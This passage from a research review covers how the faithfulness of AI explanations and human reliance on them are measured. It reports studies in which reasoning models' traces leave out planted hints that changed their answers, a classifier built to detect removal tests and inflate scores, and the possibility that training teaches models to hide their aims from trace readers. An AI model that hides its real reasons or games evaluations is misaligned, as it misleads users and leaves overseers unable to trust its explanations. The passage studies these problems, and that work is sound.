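*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared an ordinary sentiment classifier with one also trained on texts with missing words. Their accuracy was similar (92.9% and 92.4%), but the average comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights was 52.4 percentage points for the first and 45.8 for the second. The first classifier's higher score may therefore be partly due to its lack of training on incomplete texts, although the two classifiers may also have relied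 on different words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness, so a removal test counts only if the model's training covered that kind of removal. This is a reasonable requirement for developers, but an outside auditor can't retrain a finished product.

Replacing words instead of deleting them gives more natural text and sometimes very different results. *ICE* (2026) found that results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the text was altered. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the explanation was "anti-faithful", meaning it did worse than random highlights. A weakness of replacement is that the new words may carry some of the same information as the old ones.

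Developers can also inflate the scores on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure that detects when a tester has removed words from a text and changes the output only then. On articles about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's performance on ordinary texts. A single score in a product brochure would therefore mean very little, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still useful for comparing two sets of highlights on the same model, with random highlights as a baseline.

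### Planted hints and reasoning traces

Testers can edit a reasoning trace in much the same way. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. When testers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12. The model may never have relied on that step, or it may have had several ways to reach the answer and used another when that one was removed. On harder problems, models often need the trace to get the answer, but its content may still matter less than it seems, because some models improve when they write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering.

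Editing a trace can show whether its steps affect the answer, but it can't reveal a cause that the trace leaves out. To test for such omissions, researchers introduce a cause themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions whose correct option always had the same letter, then tested them on new questions. The pattern drew the models towards that letter, reducing the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

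Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. The experimenters planted six kinds of hints and counted how often the reasoning trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

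Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then answered every question again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from another answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the model had acknowledged relying on the hint in its reasoning trace. The faithfulness rate, the share of influenced answers for which the model acknowledged the hint, was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate.

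Young also scored the traces with a second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods gave considerably different results.

| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
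| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the disagreement about the professor probably comes from traces in which the model mentions the professor's opinion but presents the answer as its own conclusion. A phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgment, while a stricter judge requires a statement that the opinion influenced the answer.

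For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a more lenient judge, and possible changes to the model between the tests. A faithfulness rate therefore applies only to the hints and judge used to measure it. In both experiments, many traces still left out a hint that had changed the answer.

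People who read only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces they influenced but in only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks models suppress mentions of the hints, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

A model that is unsure of an answer may also switch to the hinted option by chance, and the test would wrongly count its explanation as inaccurate for not mentioning the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

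Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that no short text could describe everything that happens inside a large network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested small models whose traces almost always failed the hint test, and found that many of those traces mattered in other ways. In one model, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of the cases that the hint test had marked as unfaithful. They also let models answer repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 traces. More attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

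An incomplete trace is different from a false one, but it can still omit what someone needs to know when deciding how much to trust the answer. That person usually sees only one trace, and the missing item may have been enough to change the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they also point out that passing one is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a trace can mention the hint and still contain other steps that had no effect on the answer.

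### Predicting what the system will do next

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because newer models are harder to sway with a planted hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They recommend testing instead whether an explanation helps its reader predict what the system will do in similar cases, a property called simulatability. An explanation that correctly reports how the system decides should improve those predictions.

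Suppose a language model says that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. A reader then sees a second patient who differs only in being younger, and has to predict the model's answer. The test compares accuracy with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%, because the explanation removed a third of their mistakes. A negative gain means the explanation made their predictions worse.

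Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers predict, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was highest for predicting diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made a wrong prediction after reading them.

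One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2. A car could drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to drive on, explaining that the same number of people would die either way and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which now meant killing the men. The explanation was plausible, but it gave the wrong idea of what the model would do.

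The positive result is also limited, because most of the gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Another model's explanation was therefore nearly as helpful as the model's own. The remaining difference was consistent across families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

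Another, older difficulty with simulatability is that readers may predict a model's answer from what they know about the world, without using the explanation, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes. Subtracting the accuracy readers achieve without the explanation removes much of this effect. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped predict the model's behaviour.

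Being able to predict a system's output is also different from knowing when that output is right. A doctor who learns that a program calls every mole beside a ruler a melanoma can predict its diagnoses very well, but still has to examine the moles to know which diagnoses are wrong.

### What people's ratings measure

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier than running any of these tests. Researchers often use a satisfaction scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, in which people rate eight statements from 1 to 5 after using a system. The statements cover, among other things, whether the explanation seemed detailed enough and complete, and whether it helped them understand how the system works. Someone who has seen only the explanation can say whether it seemed complete but can't know what it left out, so the scale measures something close to plausibility.

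Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared such ratings with performance. They recruited 136 people online to judge whether an AI system had correctly answered questions about short passages. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong. For example, one passage said that Genghis Khan received the title Khagan after his death, but the system gave his posthumous title as "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Depending on their group, people saw highlights computed from the model, highlights made by other people, a written explanation by a person or by ChatGPT, a relevant extract from the passage, the answer marked in the text, or no explanation. The experimenters told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. Anyone who judged all eight answers correctly earned a small bonus.

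Among the 106 people who had seen an explanation, those who gave higher ratings tended to perform worse. Performance had a correlation of −0.25 with satisfaction, −0.38 with trust and −0.26 with rated helpfulness. Performance did not differ detectably between types of explanation. But people rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine highlights, by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale in one comparison, even though only the machine highlights came from the model's computation. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people approve of highlights that mark the words they would have marked themselves. The researchers call this explanation confirmation bias, and noticed it in themselves while preparing the experiment.

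The study's design leaves open whether satisfying explanations make people perform worse. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so nearly all the differences in performance came from the wrong answers. Half the answers were wrong by design, which gave people inclined to be suspicious an advantage. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily have lowered performance. Participants also rated their satisfaction and trust after the task, and those who had noticed several wrong answers had good reason to rate the system lower, so good performance may have caused the low ratings.

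People rated explanations of right answers as better and more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, so ratings of individual explanations did contain some information, though people may simply have been rating the answers. Either way, a developer who chose an explanation method for its average satisfaction score could not be sure that it was faithful or that it helped anyone catch mistakes.

### When the reader can check the argument

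A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and if every step is valid, the theorem is true, even if the author guessed it first and invented the proof afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe some researchers' similar view of AI explanations, that a good explanation of a correct answer can be valuable even if the model reached the answer another way. For example, a doctor can compare textbook reasons for a diagnosis with the patient, which may be more useful than a faithful account of the model's calculations. Afroogh and colleagues go further and would rather have qualified experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes than rely on post hoc explanations.

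Barez and colleagues defend demanding more of machines than of people, who also invent reasons for their decisions after the fact. In important matters, we can question people and check their answers against documents and other evidence, but reasoning traces are often used without any such check. Training can also teach a model to hide its aims from anyone reading the trace. They see faithfulness as a realistic goal for machines because researchers can inspect a model's internal computation in a way they could never inspect a person's thoughts. In a sample of 1,000 papers on reasoning traces from 2024 and 2025, classified with the help of a language model, the central claims of 21.7% depended on the assumption that traces are faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers in the sample.

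There is a strong case for ignoring faithfulness when an argument proves its conclusion and the reader can check it, as in much of mathematics and some programming. A diagnosis is different because its evidence only makes the conclusion more likely. A doctor can confirm that a mole has the irregular border and several colours listed in the explanation, but the explanation may omit evidence against the diagnosis. If the program was responding to a ruler beside the mole, its diagnosis adds nothing to what the doctor saw, even if the listed signs are all present.

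A reader who checks an argument also learns only about the case at hand. A bank could give every rejected applicant a true and relevant reason, such as a low income or a short credit history, while its program chose whom to reject by postcode. Only a comparison between applicants would reveal the pattern. Similarly, a reader could examine GPT-5.2's argument for driving straight on and find its principle of not taking active measures quite reasonable, but the model stopped applying that principle when the men and women changed places.

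## When an explanation justifies more confidence

Someone who found GPT-5.2's argument for driving straight on reasonable might become more confident in the model's judgement in general. People rarely spell out how they get from a good explanation to greater confidence, but the step depends on three premises:

1. The explanation reports how the system reached its output.
2. The reader can tell good reasoning from bad.
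3. Good reasoning makes a right output likelier.

If all three premises are true, an explanation that looks good to the reader justifies more confidence in the output. The first two resemble the conditions that Jacovi and colleagues set for intrinsic trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

### Doubts about the premises

Experiments with planted hints give good reason to doubt that explanations describe how a model reached its answer, since a model that guessed can write the same tidy paragraph as one that worked the answer out. A defender can argue that an explanation needn't be complete, as long as it generally looks worse when the process was worse. Chanda and colleagues' two-feature rule, which doctors can inspect, nearly meets this condition. The case is weaker for free text from a language model, since Mayne and colleagues' readers did nearly as well with another model's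 explanation.

Readers may also be poor judges of reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a decision tree small enough for anyone to follow. If the task needs expert knowledge, a layperson can understand every branch without knowing whether the tree uses the right criteria. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The best reply is that bad reasoning is often easier to recognise than good reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues' students could see that snow is not a good reason to classify an animal as a wolf, and readers need no expertise to object to a program that classifies texts by counting commas.

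Sensible reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A classifier that highlights the praise and answers "positive" has used relevant evidence but is wrong. Bad reasoning can also lead to right answers, as when the husky classifier got eight of ten pictures right by detecting snow. For language models, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites studies that found only a loose correlation between the correctness of a reasoning trace and the correctness of the answer. A loose correlation is enough for the premise, which only requires that good reasoning makes a right output more likely, but it means that good reasoning should raise the reader's confidence only a little.

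Even when all three premises are roughly true, an explanation may justify only a little more confidence. Suppose a program reasons well in 80% of cases, and is right 90% of the time when it reasons well and 50% of the time when it reasons badly. Overall, it is right 82% of the time. Suppose also that its explanations are faithful, and that a reader approves of 90% of the good reasoning and 30% of the bad. The program is right 87% of the time when the reader approves, so approval justifies five percentage points of extra confidence. It is right only 65% of the time when the reader disapproves. A bad-looking explanation should therefore change the reader's confidence much more than a good-looking one, because the reader already expects good explanations from a program that usually reasons well.

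*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a problem for the argument that remains even if the premises are true. An explanation derived from the case and the system's recommendation gives no new information to a perfectly rational person who already has both and knows how often such recommendations are right in such cases. It should therefore not change that person's decision. Real people, however, don't see everything that follows from what they know, which is why mathematicians need proofs even though a proof adds no information to its axioms. The value of an explanation thus depends on what its reader would otherwise have missed, so the same explanation may be useful to a student and worthless to an expert.

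Confidence can also be justified without an explanation. Bigdeli et al. (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that people can be justified in using a tool without a justification for the tool itself. A tool's record of accuracy, checked against biopsies, may give a doctor better grounds for confidence than any explanation could.

### Reports and arguments

A reader can treat an explanation as an argument for the answer, as well as a report on the system's process, and check that argument. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that decides whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. The program answers yes and draws a path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can trace the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right, even if the program is usually wrong about mazes or guessed the answer before it drew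 the path.

An argument that lets a user verify an answer has to be sound and checkable, like a mathematical proof, but it doesn't have to be faithful to how the system reached that answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. A valid path through a maze justifies near-certainty about that maze but gives little reason to expect a right answer on the next one, whereas a faithful report of the system's reasoning can justify a change of confidence in many outputs at once.

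Even in a maze, checking the explanation doesn't always show whether the answer is right. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the argument fails, but the answer may still be right because another path may be clear. An argument can also be true in every detail without supporting the answer. Suppose a program identifies one of a maze's three exits as the nearest and draws a valid path to it. The reader would still need the shortest paths to the other two exits to know whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld predict that showing one path would not help people with this task, but that showing all three would. Many of the tasks that researchers use offer even less to check. When the task is to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, for example, nobody can verify the answer at the time.

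People who can't check an argument may still be impressed by it. A patient who reads a technical paragraph about a mole might conclude that the program knows a lot about skin cancer. The patient is then treating the paragraph as evidence of how the program works, which is justified only if the paragraph is faithful. Faithfulness therefore matters most for readers who can't check the argument themselves.

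*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment whose results fit this distinction. People who used an AI system's explanations more often in their decisions reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more often reported relying on it less. The correlations were small, and people may have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the system.

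### When being convinced is evidence

Whichever way people read an explanation, they end up more or less convinced. Being convinced is evidence that an output is right only if it happens more often with right outputs than with wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(convinced | right) / P(convinced | wrong)

By Bayes' theorem, once an output has convinced someone, the odds that it is right are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities: that a right output convinces them, and that a wrong one does. If this ratio is 1, being convinced is no evidence that the output is right.

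Suppose a system is right on 70 of 100 outputs, and users accept the outputs that convince them. With no explanation, they accept 60% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation, they accept 80% of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones. With an informative explanation, they accept 80% of the right outputs but only 20% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues measure false trust, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

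| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Likelihood ratio | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 1.5 | 22% | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 56 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 1.14 | 27% | 65 |
| Informative explanation | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 4 | 10% | 80 |

Users make five more correct judgements with the persuasive explanation than with no explanation, so it would look like a success in an experiment that measured only the accuracy of their judgements. But the outputs they accept are right 73% of the time, down from 78%, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that an output is right.

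The score improves because the system is right more often than it is wrong. The persuasive explanation leads users to accept 14 more right outputs and 9 more wrong ones, a net gain of five correct judgements. Users who accepted every output without reading it would do better still, with 70 correct judgements. If the system were right on only 30 of 100 outputs and users accepted the same percentages of right and wrong outputs as before, the persuasive explanation would reduce their correct judgements from 60 to 45. At those percentages, the persuasive explanation improves the score only if the system is right more than 60% of the time. The informative explanation improves the score at any level of accuracy, because it makes users more likely to accept right outputs and less likely to accept wrong ones.

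Something similar seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding written explanations to AI advice raised people's scores for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between correct and wrong advice. People correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

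A higher likelihood ratio does not always mean better decisions, though. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with an AI system's advice, they adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the advice, settled each disagreement. The second person would have sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.3.

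This procedure was nevertheless about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, and people who received its advice had been too reluctant to change their minds. Accepting more of a good system's outputs can therefore improve accuracy on its own. But the justification is the system's record, which users could know without reading any explanations.

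### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates two things that the rate of acceptance mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person's judgements separate right outputs from wrong ones, and response bias is the person's general tendency to accept or reject. If *H* is the share of right outputs that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

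*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *d*′ is sensitivity, *c* is a common measure of bias, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell right from wrong outputs. A negative *c* means that the person leans towards accepting, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) calls a liberal bias.

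In the worked example, users without an explanation have a sensitivity of 0.51 and no bias. The persuasive explanation lowers their sensitivity to 0.32 and gives them a strong bias towards accepting (*c* = −0.68). The informative explanation raises sensitivity to 1.68 and leaves them unbiased.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the basic model behind *d*′ treats a person's impressions of signal and noise as two bell curves with the same spread, and sensitivity as the distance between their centres. Researchers often cannot check whether the spreads are the same. *d*′ also cannot be calculated for people who make no mistakes, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) deals with this by adding half a response to each count before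 calculating the shares. With that correction, someone who judges four right and four wrong outputs perfectly gets a *d*′ of 2.56, a number that depends more on the correction than on the person. Neither *d*′ nor *c* accounts for how serious each kind of error is. A doctor who thinks missing a melanoma is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy should be biased towards doing the biopsy.

False trust is easier to understand, but it depends on how often the system is right. With the informative explanation, false trust is 10% when the system is right on 70 of 100 outputs and 20% when the system is right on 50. Palod and colleagues made half of their system's answers wrong by design, so their false trust figures would not apply to a more accurate system. Someone can also get zero false trust by accepting one output they are certain about and rejecting the rest.

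### Calibration and discrimination

Some experiments ask people for the probability that an output is right instead of a yes or no. Expected calibration error then measures how far their confidence is from the system's actual accuracy. The researcher sorts the ratings into *M* bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) |conf*ₘ* − acc*ₘ*|

where *N* is the total number of ratings, *nₘ* is the number in bin *m*, conf*ₘ* is their average confidence, and acc*ₘ* is the share of those outputs that are right. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

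A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who rates every output of the 70% system at 70% has a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5, because their ratings don't separate right outputs from wrong ones. Someone who rates every right output at 60% and every wrong one at 50% has a perfect AUC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.43, because their ratings are too low for the right outputs and too high for the wrong ones. Calibration error also doesn't show whether a person is overconfident or underconfident, since both increase it.

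*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60.

Neither measure shows whether people can act usefully on their doubts. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings were better on both measures, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who replaced a model's answer with their own were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of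 the same questions.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance usually means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and thirteen reported over-reliance, which is agreement with wrong advice. Neither measure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, and the agreement rate doesn't either.

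Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this problem by asking people for an answer before and after the advice, and counting only the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

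Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an experiment where 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was right half the time. For about half the participants, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, while relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them. The researchers concluded that the explanations had not simply made people follow the AI more, because self-reliance was not significantly lower with explanations.

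The figures support a less favourable reading, that people without explanations relied on themselves more out of stubbornness than good judgement. They kept their first answer in about 72% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, but also in about 70% of the cases where it was right. Explanations raised the rate of switching to the AI's answer by 9.3 percentage points when the AI was right and 2.4 points when it was wrong. These increases differ by about 7 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the underlying figures are independent. This hints that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

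Neither measure is enough alone, because someone who never changes their mind has perfect self-reliance and no AI reliance. The two can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with similar examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People who saw examples seem to have become more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

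Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out every case where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. If an obviously bad explanation leads a doctor to notice a mistake that the doctor and the AI had both made, neither measure records the benefit. The measures also require an initial answer, which people often don't give in ordinary use. Spillner and colleagues found that asking for one changed how explanations affected reported trust, so the procedure may alter the behaviour being measured.

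Fok and Weld object to using outcomes to judge whether reliance on a system was appropriate. Two loan applicants may be identical on paper and receive the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the prediction was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would count reliance as appropriate when the system is *expected* to do better than the person, given what the person can know.

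Guo and colleagues formalize a similar idea. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the person's own answer and the AI's. This distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about ten moles, each either harmless or a melanoma, and the program is right about six. An ideal decision-maker who could tell which six would get all ten right. If the doctor follows the program on six moles but the program is right about only four of those, the doctor gets six right in total. The doctor followed the program exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, so all four mistakes came from failing to tell when the program was right.

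Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The main estimate probably exaggerates this loss because it assumes an ideal decision-maker could learn from every detail of the data, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

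## Whether empty or false explanations also raise confidence

Explanations might raise trust because people find good reasons in them, or just because reasons of any kind are reassuring. Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by giving some people empty or false explanations.

### The average effect of explanations on trust

On average, explanations seem to have a small effect on trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but the scale they use classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. If every study had compared two equal-sized groups, one with explanations and one without, a random person who saw an explanation would report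 more trust than one who did not about 61% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The results also varied much more than chance would produce. Based on Atf and Lewis's estimate of this variation, the true correlation in another similar study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38.

The 90 studies may not have measured the same thing. Some concerned data governance and ethics, others algorithmic bias or interface design. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires and thirty with methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis don't separate experiments that gave explanations to only some participants from surveys that asked people how explainable a system seemed and how much they trusted it. In a survey, the influence could run the other way, because people who already trust a system may judge it easier to understand. Atf and Lewis also treat trust as a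 matter of "confidence and predictability", which is closer to believing a system is competent than to being willing to depend on it.

Studies of clinicians are similarly mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two found that the effect depended on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no conclusion. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

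The five positive results are weaker than the count suggests. In one study of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results explainable were more inclined to trust it, which is again a correlation between two opinions. In another, about 70% of the pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. By contrast, Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays with and without explanatory annotations to 223 physicians and found that the annotations had little or no effect on trust.

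The effect on trust also depends on the type of explanation. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people who saw saliency explanations, which highlight the influential parts of an input, reported less trust than people who saw bar charts or no explanation, but found the system more predictable than the bar-chart group did. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites two experiments in which counterfactual explanations affected trust and two in which they did not. In its own experiment, counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance, while those that gave a single value did not.

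These averages do not show whether the explanations were accurate enough to justify the trust people placed in them. Rosenbacke notes that nobody had critically evaluated whether the explanations in the ten clinical studies were valid.

### Experiments in which bad explanations worked

The idea that an empty reason can persuade comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. A researcher approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. If the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone waiting to use a copying machine, 93% agreed. Langer called such reasons placebic, after the placebo pill.

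In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten got real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calories and other values, and how certain each recommendation was.

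Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described their results but did not test them statistically. A difference of four to none between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic explanations were also not quite empty. In one, users read that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to this promise, which the group without explanations apparently did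 not see, rather than to the empty reason attached to it.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a later placebo test with far more data, but it used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The models judged 60 forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. For each forecast, they chose one of four ranges to estimate its error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the data and a list of how much each input had contributed to the forecast. In some conditions they also read a written explanation, either of that forecast or of a different one.

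| Written explanation | Judgements | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Of this forecast | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Of a different forecast | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

All 600 judgements concern the same 60 forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. However, the effect of the mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance, and in another of their experiments with the same task, adding a genuine explanation did not detectably raise confidence. The researchers say the next step must be tests with human readers.

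They found a larger effect in their last experiment, in which they corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked the models which forecasts were unreliable. The models spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without written explanations and 15% with them. The explanations correctly described how the corrupted inputs had contributed to the forecasts, but presented the results as if they made sense. A faithful explanation can therefore also give false reassurance, at least to a language model.

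Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested whether people would notice errors that an explanation made visible. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants read each CV and saw a suitability score from a supposed algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers shifted the bars downward as well. One chart counted an applicant's final grade and English heavily against them, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

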